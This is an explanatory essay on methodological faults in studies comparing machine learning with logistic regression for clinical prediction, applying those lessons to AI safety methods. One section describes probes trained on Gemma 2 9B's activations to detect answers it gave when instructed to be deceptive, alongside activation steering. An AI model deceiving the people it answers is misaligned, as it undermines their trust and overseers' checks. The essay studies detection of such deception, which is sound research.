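# What medical reviews of machine learning versus regression teach about testing AI safety methods

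## What is being compared, in medicine and in AI safety?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of some outcome, such as death within five years of an operation, from facts a doctor can look up. Logistic regression, a statistical method with a fixed and fairly simple form, has long been the standard way to build one. Many researchers now use machine learning instead and often report that it predicts better. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, gathered 282 such comparisons and found that machine learning did better on average only in those at high risk of bias, a term explained below. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, make much the same kind of claim about their own methods, so it is worth checking their work for the faults that reviewers found in medicine.

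### One patient, two models

*Machine learning and logistic regression in estimating survival* (Thorn, Lavery and colleagues, 2026) studied 516 Danish patients who had surgery for a soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Within five years, 226 of them had died. The researchers tried to predict these deaths using nine facts about each patient, including age, the tumour's size, grade and place in the body, and whether chemotherapy began within three months of surgery. An invented example is a 63-year-old woman with a grade 3 tumour, 10 centimetres across, in her trunk.

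*Logistic regression* multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, write it as

P(Y = 1) = exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ))

Here Y = 1 is the outcome (death), the X's are the facts about the patient and the β's are the weights. A computer picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Suppose the woman's sum is 0.4. Then exp(0.4) is about 1.49, and her predicted risk is 1.49 divided by 2.49, or 60%. Each extra centimetre of tumour adds the same amount to the sum whatever her age, unless the researcher changes the formula by hand, such as by adding a curve or an interaction, where the effect of one fact depends on another.

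A *random forest* uses a collection of decision trees instead of such a formula. One widely used program grows 500 trees by default. Each tree is a branching series of questions, such as "Is the tumour larger than 8 centimetres?" and "Is it grade 3?" The program grows each tree on a random draw from the patients and chooses each question from a few randomly selected facts, so the trees differ. The woman's facts lead to one end point in each tree, which determines that tree's vote for death or survival. Researchers commonly take the share of votes as the probability, as *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) explains. If 310 of the 500 trees vote for death, her predicted risk is 62%.

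The forest is a *flexible model*: it learns curves and interactions without anyone specifying their form. Neural networks are flexible in the same sense. Couronné and colleagues simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, and where they had built in an interaction or a curve, the forest picked it up and a plain regression could not. So if tumour size matters far more in old patients than in young ones, a forest may well predict better, even if nobody suspected the interaction beforehand. But forests need more data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a forest could need more than 20 times as many events (here, deaths) per candidate predictor as a regression did.

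A forest also has *hyperparameters*, settings that someone chooses before training, such as the number of facts to consider at each branching or the smallest group of patients in which a branch may end. Researchers can leave these at their default values or tune them, which means trying several values and keeping the best. Regression also has a hyperparameter if the researcher adds a penalty on large weights. Hu and colleagues complain that many studies call any penalised regression "machine learning", so papers differ in which methods they count as machine learning and which as regression.

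### Scoring the predictions

Most of these studies score a model by its *AUC* ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. It can be computed as the share of all such pairs that the model puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

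*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* (Issa, Trad and colleagues, 2026) lists the predicted risks of death within 30 days of hip-fracture surgery for 20 real patients. Six of these patients, three who died and three who lived, are enough for the arithmetic. The flexible model uses boosted trees, which a program builds one after another so that later trees correct the errors of earlier ones.

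| Patient | Age | Outcome | Risk from regression | Risk from boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | survived | 2% | 3% |
| B | 90 | survived | 6% | 5% |
| C | 90 | survived | 12% | 15% |
| D | 73 | died | 4% | 10% |
| E | 75 | died | 9% | 19% |
| F | 90 | died | 11% | 8% |

Pairing each of the three patients who died with each of the three survivors gives nine pairs. The regression gives D a higher risk than A only, and gives E and F higher risks than A and B. It therefore ranks five of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.56. The boosted trees give D and F higher risks than A and B, and E a higher risk than all three survivors, so they rank seven pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.) The difference of 0.22 comes from only two pairs. Across all 47,276 patients in the study, the AUC was 0.756 for the regression and 0.772 for the boosted trees.

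The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every risk in the table would leave both AUCs unchanged, so the AUC doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

It also matters which patients' risks are paired. Thorn and colleagues set aside 155 of their 516 patients as a *test set*, data used only to measure performance and not to build the models. They tuned their models on the other 361 by cross-validation, dividing the patients into five parts, fitting the model on four, checking it on the fifth, and rotating. On those 361 training patients, the finished forest had an AUC of 0.94 and the regression 0.77. On the test set, the forest fell to 0.65 and the regression only to 0.74. The forest's fall is far too big to be due to chance. It came from *overfitting*, which means the forest had been fitted to accidents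 of the training patients that did not recur in new ones. It is less certain that regression is the better method for this disease, since the 95% confidence intervals of the two test results overlap (0.56 to 0.74 for the forest, 0.66 to 0.82 for the regression).

A test set protects against overfitting only if it isn't used to build the model. *Leakage* is the use, during model building, of information that should have been unavailable. The simplest case is a researcher using the test patients' data to help choose the model. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, which concerns patients with brain injuries, describes how to prevent this by choosing the algorithm through cross-validation on the training patients alone and using the test set only afterwards. Leakage can also occur when a predictor is recorded after the forecast would be made.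 Issa and colleagues built a second set of models for use after the operation, and the AUC of the best one rose to 0.865. Its predictors of death within 30 days include cardiac arrest and length of hospital stay. A doctor making a forecast on the second day cannot know how long the stay will be, so whether this counts as leakage depends on when the model would be used.

In all these studies, regression is the *baseline*, the simpler or established method against which researchers compare a new one. A typical clinical paper claims that the new model predicts better. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A New Random Forest Algorithm-Based Prediction Model of Post-operative Mortality*, predicted death within a year of hip-fracture surgery and concluded that their forest had better predictive ability than logistic regression. Its test AUC was 0.813, against 0.797 for regression. The test set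 held 177 patients, of whom 26 died, which makes 3,926 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The gap of 0.016 amounts to about 63 of these pairs. Each patient who died appears in 151 pairs, so a different ranking of one such patient could have eliminated the advantage. Issa and colleagues also found a gap of 0.016, and theirs deserves far more trust because it rests on more than 47,000 patients. Even so, they call the machine-learning models only "slightly superior".

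### Reviews of many studies

With hundreds of such papers in print, a reader can find one to support almost any view. A *systematic review* is meant to prevent such selective citation. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a guideline for reporting these reviews, defines one as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. The reviewers fix their search terms and inclusion rules, then extract the same details from every study that qualifies. Many then do a *meta-analysis*, which combines the studies' estimates into one summary figure and takes account of how precise each estimate is.

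Averaging studies does not remove a fault that many of them share. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its handbook that if the less rigorous studies exaggerate an effect, a meta-analysis can show a benefit where none exists. Reviewers therefore judge each study's *risk of bias*, the possibility that its design distorted its result. Cochrane distinguishes bias, which is systematic error that pushes results in one direction, from random error. Reviewers call it a "risk" because a flawed study may still produce the right answer.

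For prediction models, reviewers often use a checklist called PROBAST. In *Clinical prediction models for the management of blunt chest trauma*, two reviewers independently answered its 20 questions about each study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and a third settled their disagreements. Reviewers use PROBAST mainly to detect over-optimistic estimates of performance, which usually come from overfitting. Its successor for machine learning, PROBAST+AI, also covers leakage, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. Reviewers must still judge the risk of bias themselves, and a "high risk" rating does not show that a particular result is wrong.

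### Two safety methods

A *safety method* is a technique for detecting, explaining, preventing or correcting harmful behaviour in an AI system. Many safety methods for language models work on the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the text or of the model's behaviour. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes to flag deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model. They gave the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They recorded the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not just learn whether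 the statement turned out true. They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. This newer method therefore uses the older one from medicine, with activations as inputs instead of variables such as age and tumour size.

Natarajan and colleagues' baseline was a probe trained with a pair of instructions from earlier research. It had a mean AUC of 0.689 across ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. They then wrote 57 other pairs with the help of a language model and chose the probe that did best on a small set of held-out examples, which reached 0.721. The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, so it behaves much like an influential hyperparameter. Natarajan and colleagues searched over wordings for the new probe but not for the baseline.

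Natarajan and colleagues also report a mean of 0.797, which they get by choosing, for each dataset, the probe that did best on that same dataset. In a clinical paper this would be leakage. They disclose this and call the figure a "post-hoc oracle", a ceiling, though they add that experiments on synthetic data suggest it may be achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

Some probe papers lead with an accuracy score alone. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports a best accuracy of more than 90% in separating deceptive from non-deceptive arguments. That is well above chance, but a reader still needs to know how a simpler detector would do on the same arguments.

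*Steering* changes a model's output by altering its activations while it generates text. The simplest version replaces each activation h with h + αz, where z is a fixed list of numbers called a steering vector and α sets the strength. One way to find z is to take the average activation over texts that show a trait and subtract the average over texts that do not. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how researchers have tried to use these vectors to suppress invented facts and to make replies safe without blanket refusals.

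In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) observed that a written instruction changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally at every token. To imitate the instruction's effect, they trained a small add-on that reads each token's activations and sets the strength of the push there. They report that it outperforms existing activation steering methods on three benchmarks (standard tests) and compares favourably with prompting on two of them.

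The second half of that claim is harder to support. Prompting, which means telling the model in words what to do, is the obvious simple alternative. On one such benchmark, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), prompting beat every existing steering method tested, including those based on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as many features with few active at once. A new technique could have beaten every other steering method on that test and still done worse than prompting.

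The scoring differs from medicine's. In AxBench, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, fits the request and reads fluently, and a zero on any of these makes the total zero. Wu and colleagues take a familiar precaution against overfitting by choosing the steering strength on half of the requests and scoring it on the other half.

The forest for hip fractures, the deception probe and the steering add-on each come with an *outperformance claim*, a statement that a new method does better than a named baseline on some test. If such a claim is false, a hospital that accepts it may end up with a more complicated calculator that predicts no better, and an AI company that accepts one about a deception detector may replace a simple check that worked. What evidence should an outperformance claim need before anyone acts on it?

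## What did the 2019 review of machine learning and logistic regression find?

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou and colleagues checked whether the results of comparing machine learning with logistic regression depend on how carefully the comparison was done. Of their 282 comparisons, 145 had none of five listed faults, and the average advantage of machine learning in these was zero. How far that average can be trusted depends on what the reviewers counted as a fault and how precisely they could measure the average.

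### The 71 studies

The reviewers searched Medline, a database of medical papers, on 8 August 2017 for work published since the start of 2016. They found 927 papers, excluded 802 based on the title or abstract and another 54 after reading the full text, and kept 71. They included papers that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a yes-or-no outcome in individual patients from at least two predictors. They left out papers that introduced a new modelling technique, classified single images or signals, or used data with a very large number of measurements per patient.

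The review counted penalised regression as regression, so "machine learning" here mainly means single classification trees (30 studies), random forests (28), neural networks (26) and support vector machines (24), which fit the boundary that best separates two groups. In 22 of the 26 neural network studies, the networks had only one hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep learning.

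Most of the studies were small. The median sample was 1,250 patients, with a range from 72 to almost four million. The median study considered 19 predictors, and the median number of events per predictor in the training data was 8, where an event is a patient in the rarer of the two outcome groups. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) had already measured how many events different models need in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They enlarged three real patient datasets by copying them, generated artificial outcomes, and fitted five kinds of model to increasingly large samples, 100 times at each size. Regression reached a stable AUC at roughly 20 to 50 events per predictor. Forests, neural networks and support vector machines could need more than ten times as many, and their scores on the training data were often still too optimistic above 200 events per predictor. By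 that measure, a typical study in the review had too little data even for regression, so the review is mostly evidence about how the methods compare when data are scarce.

### Five signs of an unfair comparison

Many papers reported results for several algorithms or outcomes, so the reviewers rated each comparison separately. They asked whether each of five faults was present and answered "no", "unclear" or "yes". A single "yes" or "unclear" put the comparison at high risk of bias.

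| Possible fault | Comparisons with "yes" or "unclear" (of 282) | Studies with at least one (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or biased validation, such as building a model with help from the test data | 119 | 48 |
| Using the data to preselect predictors for one model but not the other | 39 | 24 |
| Cutting continuous predictors into categories for one model but not the other | 44 | 16 |
| Offering the two models different predictors | 14 | 6 |
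| Correcting for a rare outcome in one model only | 5 | 3 |

An example of the third fault is giving the regression only "over 65" or "65 and under" while giving the forest each patient's exact age. The forest then has more information, so a better score is weak evidence that its algorithm is better.

Validation was by far the most common problem. One fault was enough for a high-risk rating, so all 119 comparisons with doubtful validation are among the 137 at high risk. The remaining 18 were rated high risk for one or more of the other four faults.

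At the level of whole studies, 48 of the 71 (68%) had unclear or potentially biased validation for at least one model. Twenty-nine studies (41%) relied on one random split into training and test data, and 19 of these had a validation problem. Another 25 used resampling, such as cross-validation, and 19 of those had one too. Seven studies (10%) did no validation at all. Seven others tested their models on later patients, another centre or a separate dataset, and all of these passed. (The remaining three handled validation differently for different algorithms.)

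The most common reason for a bad mark was missing information. In 27 studies, the reviewers couldn't tell which data the researchers had used to tune the hyperparameters. Definite faults were rarer. For example, five studies optimised a model on the test data, and three reported only their best machine-learning results. Treating "unclear" like "yes" is cautious, but it groups badly reported work with badly done work, and some of the high-risk comparisons were probably sound.

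The reviewers also noted some oddities that their five questions were not designed to catch. One team reported that its regression had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, but also that it flagged 84% of the patients with the outcome and cleared 87% of those without it. These numbers cannot all be right for the same data. Every flagged patient has a higher predicted risk than every cleared one, so if we pair each patient who had the outcome with each who didn't, the model must have ranked at least 0.84 × 0.87, or 73%, of the pairs correctly. That would make the AUC at least 0.73. The lowest regression AUC among the review's 282 comparisons is also 0.52, so the team's figure seems to have gone into the review's average.

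### How the reviewers measured the gap

The obvious measure is the AUC of machine learning minus the AUC of regression. But the same difference can mean very different things. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.72 corrects 2 of every 30 wrongly ordered pairs, while one that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 corrects 2 of every 5. The reviewers therefore converted each AUC first:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

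The fraction in brackets is the number of correctly ordered pairs for each wrongly ordered one. For an AUC of 0.75 it is 3, so the logit is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. A rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.72 is an increase of 0.10 on the logit scale, and a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 is an increase of 0.53.

The conversion also has a statistical reason. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, point out that a meta-analysis typically assumes that true performance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, across studies. A bell curve fits the AUC badly near its upper limit of 1, and converting to the logit avoids this problem because the logit has no limit.

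The reviewers then ran a *meta-regression*, which Cochrane describes as a regression in which the outcome is a study's result and the explanatory variables are features of the study. Here the outcome was the logit(AUC) of machine learning minus that of regression, and the feature of interest was the risk of bias. Comparisons from one paper often share the same patients, so the model included a random effect for each paper, a term that allows results from the same paper to resemble each other. The reviewers also weighted each comparison by the square root of its validation sample size, so a comparison tested on 10,000 patients counted ten times as much as one tested on 100. Weighting by the sample size itself would have made it count 100 times as much.

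The review took each AUC from an external validation if there was one, otherwise from an internal validation, and otherwise from the training data. Studies without any validation were therefore scored on their training data, which can greatly overstate how well a flexible model performs, as it did for the sarcoma forest. The comparisons from these studies were all in the high-risk group.

Only 58 of the 71 papers had usable comparisons, mostly because the others reported no AUC or reported it for only some algorithms. Van Calster, Ma and colleagues (2019), who co-wrote the review, posted the extracted data and analysis code online, so anyone can rerun the calculation.

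### The result

A logit gap is hard to interpret, so the last column of this table shows what it means for a regression with an AUC of 0.75. For example, adding 0.34 to the logit multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect pairs by exp(0.34), or 1.40. This raises the ratio from 3 to about 4.2, which corresponds to an AUC of 4.2 / 5.2, or 0.81.

| Comparisons | Number | Average gap in logit(AUC), with 95% confidence interval | AUC of machine learning if regression has 0.75 |
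|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |

The converted figures depend on the regression's score. If the regression scored 0.90, the same gap of 0.34 would raise machine learning's score to only 0.93.

Results for neural networks differed most between high-risk and low-risk comparisons. In high-risk comparisons, their average gap over regression was 0.71, enough to raise 0.75 to 0.86. In low-risk comparisons it was −0.12, which would put them slightly behind regression, at 0.73 against 0.75, although the interval includes zero.

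The low-risk average includes single classification trees, a weak method that few people would now choose. Trees did badly, with a gap of −0.34, but including them does not hide an advantage for the other four groups of algorithms. The averages for those groups all lie between −0.12 and 0.06, and each of their intervals includes zero. Random forests did best, at 0.06 (−0.15 to 0.26). That corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75 for regression, with anything from 0.72 to 0.80 compatible with the data. An advantage for boosted trees, the flexible model in Issa and colleagues' hip-fracture study, could still be hidden, because the reviewers put them in a mixed group with much simpler methods and gave no separate figure.

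### Did the faults cause the advantage?

The difference between the high-risk and low-risk comparisons is probably not due to chance. Their confidence intervals barely miss overlapping, with one ending at 0.18 and the other starting at 0.20. Cochrane advises that when the confidence intervals of two subgroups do not overlap, the difference is statistically significant.

It is harder to say that the faults produced the advantage because, as Cochrane stresses, any comparison between groups of studies is observational. Nobody randomly assigned research teams to validate their models well or badly, and the teams that did it badly may have differed in other ways that matter. Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants, where a strong link between a sibling donor's age and the transplant's success probably reflects the recipient's age, since siblings tend to be close in age.

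Tuning is a plausible confounder of this kind. Studies were marked down if they tuned a model without explaining which data they tuned it on, as 27 did. Studies that left a model at its default settings could not be marked down for this, so the low-risk group may contain more untuned forests and networks than the high-risk group. If tuning helps these models, some of the high-risk advantage could be real. The reviewers acknowledge that they did not investigate how tuning, sample size or the number of predictors affects the gap, and Hu and colleagues make the same criticism. The reviewers suggest varying these factors on the same datasets, which would remove the confounding.

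Some researchers argue that flexible models show their advantage only with a great many predictors. All 23 of the review's comparisons with more than 100 predictors were at high risk of bias, so the finding of zero difference among low-risk comparisons does not cover such cases. But these 23 comparisons do not support the argument, because their median difference in AUC was −0.005, very slightly in favour of regression. They are also unlikely to explain machine learning's advantage in the high-risk group.

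However, many of the regressions had a weakness that should have helped the flexible models, which are designed to find curves and interactions. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly investigated whether a predictor's effect on the outcome followed a curve, and 63 did not mention interactions at all. In 20 studies the researchers cut some or all of the continuous predictors into categories, which loses information. None of the five questions covers these problems, provided the researchers treated both models alike, so a comparison with a crude regression could still count as low-risk. Yet the flexible models gained nothing on average in the low-risk group, and unusually strong regressions do not explain that result. Perhaps there were few strong curves or interactions to find, or the samples were too small to find them.

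Together, these points suggest that biased comparison probably explains much of the apparent advantage, though we cannot tell from the review how much. The strongest reason to think so is the main fault, because a flexible model has more freedom to exploit any leakage.

### What the title adds

The review's title says it "shows no performance benefit", which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The abstract ends with a weaker one, that the reviewers "found no evidence of superior performance". A study can fail to find a benefit because it is too imprecise to detect one.

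Some medical reviewers make this mistake. Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of ‘no difference’ or ‘no effect’*, checked the abstracts of systematic reviews published in 2017 and found unqualified claims of no difference or no effect in 36 of 460 Cochrane reviews (7.8%) and 13 of 218 other reviews (6.0%). An earlier survey had found them in 21.3% of Cochrane abstracts from 2001 and 2002. Marson Smith and colleagues recommend using the confidence interval to judge how confidently one can rule out a difference that would matter.

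For a regression with an AUC of 0.75, the low-risk interval rules out an average advantage that would raise machine learning's AUC much above 0.78. The boosted trees in Issa and colleagues' study led by 0.772 to 0.756, which is a gap of 0.09 on the logit scale, half the interval's upper limit of 0.18. The review is therefore compatible with an average benefit or harm of that size. The interval is this wide partly because the 145 comparisons are far from independent. The full set of 282 came from 58 papers, about five from each.

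The title is also broader than the evidence. "Performance" means AUC, since most of the studies did not assess calibration. "Clinical prediction models" means models built on ordinary tables of patient data, in papers published over about 20 months. The reviewers suggest that machine learning does best where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and that this is often not true of clinical prediction. Their result gives no reason to doubt the value of neural networks for reading scans.

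One phrase in the review's summary of key findings became more careful before publication. The accepted manuscript described the AUCs as similar "when fair comparisons were made". The published version changed this to "when comparisons were at low risk of bias", which is better, because passing the five risk-of-bias questions doesn't make a comparison fair in every respect. The title stayed the same, and people repeat it. In 2025, Hu and colleagues reported that the low-risk comparisons "showed no performance benefit", although they added that this applies only to the AUC.

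Even the more modest wording counts against the claims that machine learning outperforms logistic regression, because anyone who wants a hospital to replace a simple model with a complicated one has to show that the complicated one is better.

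## Do later reviews and benchmarks agree?

Later studies mostly agree that flexible models gain little over regression on ordinary patient records, but they don't agree that the average gain is zero. Two reviews of cancer survival, published within a month of each other in late 2025, reached opposite conclusions. Much of that disagreement comes from how the reviewers combined the evidence and what they counted as machine learning. A large benchmark also found a clear advantage for random forests, which is harder to explain.

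### Two reviews of cancer survival

Both reviews concern survival models, which predict how long patients will live. The usual baseline is the Cox proportional hazards model. It gives each patient a hazard, which is the rate of death at time t among people still alive then:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that all patients share, the X's are facts about the patient, and the β's are their weights, as in logistic regression. If a grade 3 tumour has a weight of 0.7, it multiplies the hazard by exp(0.7), or about 2, at every moment after surgery. Researchers usually score the model with the *C-index*, which extends the AUC to survival times. It is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk died first.

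Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction*, found 21 observational studies that compared the two approaches. They pooled the seven that reported confidence intervals, got a difference of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.03), and concluded that machine learning was not superior. Their abstract calls the figure a "standardized" mean difference, which normally means a difference divided by a standard deviation. The interval rules out an average gain of more than about 0.03 if the figure is a plain difference in AUC or C-index, but a standardised difference doesn't translate directly into C-index points.

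O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 196 studies in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* and compared results from the 39 with usable C-index figures for overall survival. They found that machine learning predicted better in every type of cancer except cervical. But studies that introduced a new method usually found that it performed best, and the reviewers suspected bias in study design or publication.

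### Counting wins and averaging gaps

Huang and colleagues averaged the size of the difference, while O'Donnell and colleagues looked at which models did better for each cancer. These two approaches can give different answers on the same studies, because a lead of 0.002 counts as a win just as a lead of 0.2 does. Papers also tend to test several flexible models against one regression. If a study compares a Cox model with three flexible models and all four are equally good, there is a three in four chance that a flexible model will score highest. *Application of machine learning in predicting survival outcomes involving real-world data* (2023) counts wins in this way, and reports that machine learning did better in 15 of 17 studies. That result is compatible with an average difference as small as the one Huang and colleagues found.

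The finding for "almost all" cancers also rests on fewer studies than it seems to. One paper supplies ten of the datasets in O'Donnell and colleagues' comparison and is their only source for melanoma and for liver, ovarian and thyroid cancer.

Other reviews average the scores of machine-learning models from one set of studies and of regression models from another. The patients then differ as well as the models, so the two comparisons below are not good evidence about the algorithms. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), which concerns a complication of stomach cancer surgery, the pooled AUC was 0.846 for machine learning (two studies) and 0.775 for regression (four studies), and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), a review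 about stroke patients, regression scored higher, with a mean AUC of 0.83 against 0.81 for machine learning, yet the review describes machine learning as "generally superior or equivalent".

### What the bias ratings change

The 2019 review's main result came from separating comparisons by risk of bias. O'Donnell and colleagues checked for faults in their 196 studies and found leakage in nine, which used the outcome to select predictors from the whole dataset before splitting it. Another 13 did not make clear when they made this selection. But the reviewers chose the 39 studies for their comparison based on the outcome and score reported, without requiring a low risk of bias.

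A review of lung cancer shows how much the ratings can matter. Didier, Nigro and colleagues (2024), in *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, applied the 2019 review's five questions to 12 studies and pooled the six that reported confidence intervals. In the abstract they give average scores of 0.78 for machine learning and 0.70 for logistic regression, and call machine learning superior. In the results they give 0.70 (0.66 to 0.75) and 0.62 (0.56 to 0.69), and add that the difference is not statistically significant. The six studies look like this:

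| Patients | Machine learning | Regression | Gap | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 | High |
| 657 | 0.717 | 0.665 | 0.052 | High |
| 1,005 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 | High |
| 7,805 | 0.725 | 0.726 | −0.001 | Low |
| 28,873 | 0.771 | 0.537 | 0.234 | Low |
| 137,906 | 0.665 | 0.671 | −0.006 | Low |

All three high-risk studies gave the two models different predictors, and machine learning did better in all three. In two of the three low-risk studies, which together had more than 145,000 patients, machine learning had no advantage. It had a very large advantage in the third, but only because the regression scored 0.537, hardly better than chance. Didier and colleagues cite another lung cancer study in which cancer stage alone gave a score of 0.69, so the regression was probably badly built. The five questions did not reveal this problem. With so few studies, one weak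 regression is enough to make the low-risk evidence look favourable to machine learning.

### What counts as machine learning?

The reviewers also disagree about penalised regression. A penalised Cox model is an ordinary Cox model fitted with a penalty on large weights. In the LASSO version, the penalty is a hyperparameter λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes some weights to exactly zero. The penalty helps when there are many predictors and few deaths, because an ordinary Cox model then overfits or cannot be fitted.

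O'Donnell and colleagues count penalised regression as machine learning, and 71 of their 196 studies used it. The 2019 review counted penalised logistic regression as ordinary regression. If adding a penalty improves a regression model, the improvement therefore counts in favour of machine learning under O'Donnell and colleagues' definition, but strengthens the regression baseline under the 2019 definition. O'Donnell and colleagues found that penalised models generally beat the ordinary Cox model but did worst among the methods classed as machine learning.

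Papers don't agree on whether penalised regression counts as machine learning. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* (2022) treats penalised Cox models as statistical methods, while *Prognostic Value of Systemic Inflammation Markers and Clinical Factors* (2026), a study of brain tumours, lists three of them among its "ten machine learning methods". Hu and colleagues classify models by tuning, so they count a regression as machine learning if its penalty is chosen by cross-validation. That is a reasonable description of how researchers build the model, but it doesn't help here because penalised regression cannot learn a curve or an interaction by itself. If we want to know whether the ability to learn these improves predictions, penalised regression belongs with the baselines.

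### A neutral benchmark of survival models

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running all the methods themselves. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 34 public datasets in *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data*. "Neutral" means that they were not promoting any of the methods. Each dataset had at least 100 events and fewer predictors than observations. The researchers invited the software's maintainers to comment on the settings, then tuned the models using only the training data, with 50 trials for each hyperparameter in most cases.

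They ran the experiment twice, tuning the models once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score, which is roughly the average squared gap between predicted survival probabilities and actual outcomes. Unlike the C-index, the Brier score also depends on calibration.

No model did significantly better than the Cox model on either score. The top models on the C-index were a mix of boosted and classical models. On the Brier score, only a type of random forest and CoxBoost ranked above Cox. CoxBoost fits a Cox-type model in many small steps. Burk and colleagues class it as machine learning, even though it adds up weighted predictors much as a regression does, but they class penalised Cox models as classical.

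"Not significantly better" does not mean "equal". Burk and colleagues ranked the models on each dataset and tested the differences in average rank. For k models and N datasets, the standard formula for the smallest difference that counts as significant is

critical difference = z × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

With 21 models and 34 datasets, the square root is 1.50. Allowing for 20 comparisons with the Cox model at an overall 5% level makes z about 3.02, so another model has to average about 4.5 places above Cox to pass the test. Most of the forests and boosted models averaged between 6.5 and 8 on the C-index. If Cox averaged seventh place, another model would have had to average between second and third. A model could easily beat Cox on most datasets and still fail this test. Adding more models also increases the required gap, and ranks don't show how much better one model was than another. The benchmark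 therefore gives strong evidence that no tested model dominates Cox, but it doesn't rule out a modest average advantage.

Rankings also differed between datasets, which the average does not show. The Cox model rarely ranked first on an individual dataset. On datasets where a statistical test suggested that the Cox model's assumptions were wrong, two boosted models ranked highest on the C-index and two kinds of forest ranked highest on the Brier score. Boosted models also ranked higher on datasets with at least 1,000 observations, while Cox and CoxBoost led on smaller ones. These two patterns overlap because the test detects wrong assumptions more easily in large datasets.

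*Comparison of the Cox proportional hazards model and Random Survival Forest algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2025), another neutral comparison, is somewhat more favorable to forests. It used real and simulated data from clinical trials, and the forest usually beat Cox on the C-index. That matters if doctors only need to rank patients, but it isn't enough if they use the probabilities themselves. In Burk and colleagues' benchmark, several flexible models matched Cox on the C-index but ranked noticeably lower on the Brier score.

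### The evidence for flexible models

The most favourable recent meta-analysis, *Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* (Mandrina, Gevorkyan and colleagues, 2026), found an average AUC gain of 0.04 (0.02 to 0.07) over conventional methods. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines only eight comparisons from five studies, and their results were inconsistent. I² was 82%, which means that most of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

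In three of the five studies, the conventional method was TNM staging, a code for how far the tumour has grown and spread. A model that also uses facts such as the patient's age ought to beat staging whatever algorithm it uses. In one of the three, staging scored 0.670, a random forest 0.700, a form of logistic regression 0.740 and a deep network 0.750. Regression achieved nearly all of the improvement, but Mandrina and colleagues counted it as an AI method. The other two studies used regression as the conventional method. In one, machine learning and the LASSO tied at 0.800. In the other, a neural network scored 0.868 and a Cox model 0.796, but a forest scored only 0.793.

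The benchmark by Couronné and colleagues is much harder to dismiss. They compared a random forest with default settings to a plain logistic regression on 243 datasets, and evaluated both with the same repeated cross-validation. The forest had the higher AUC on 72% of the datasets, and its AUC was higher by 0.041 on average (0.031 to 0.053). It also had the better Brier score on average. The gain was only slightly smaller in the 67 datasets from medicine and the biosciences.

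The average AUCs were 0.867 and 0.826, a difference of 0.32 on the logit scale. That is close to the 0.34 gap in the 2019 review's high-risk comparisons and well outside the interval for its low-risk ones. So a random forest can lead by this much without biased validation, which is probably the best evidence against reading the 2019 result as a general rule.
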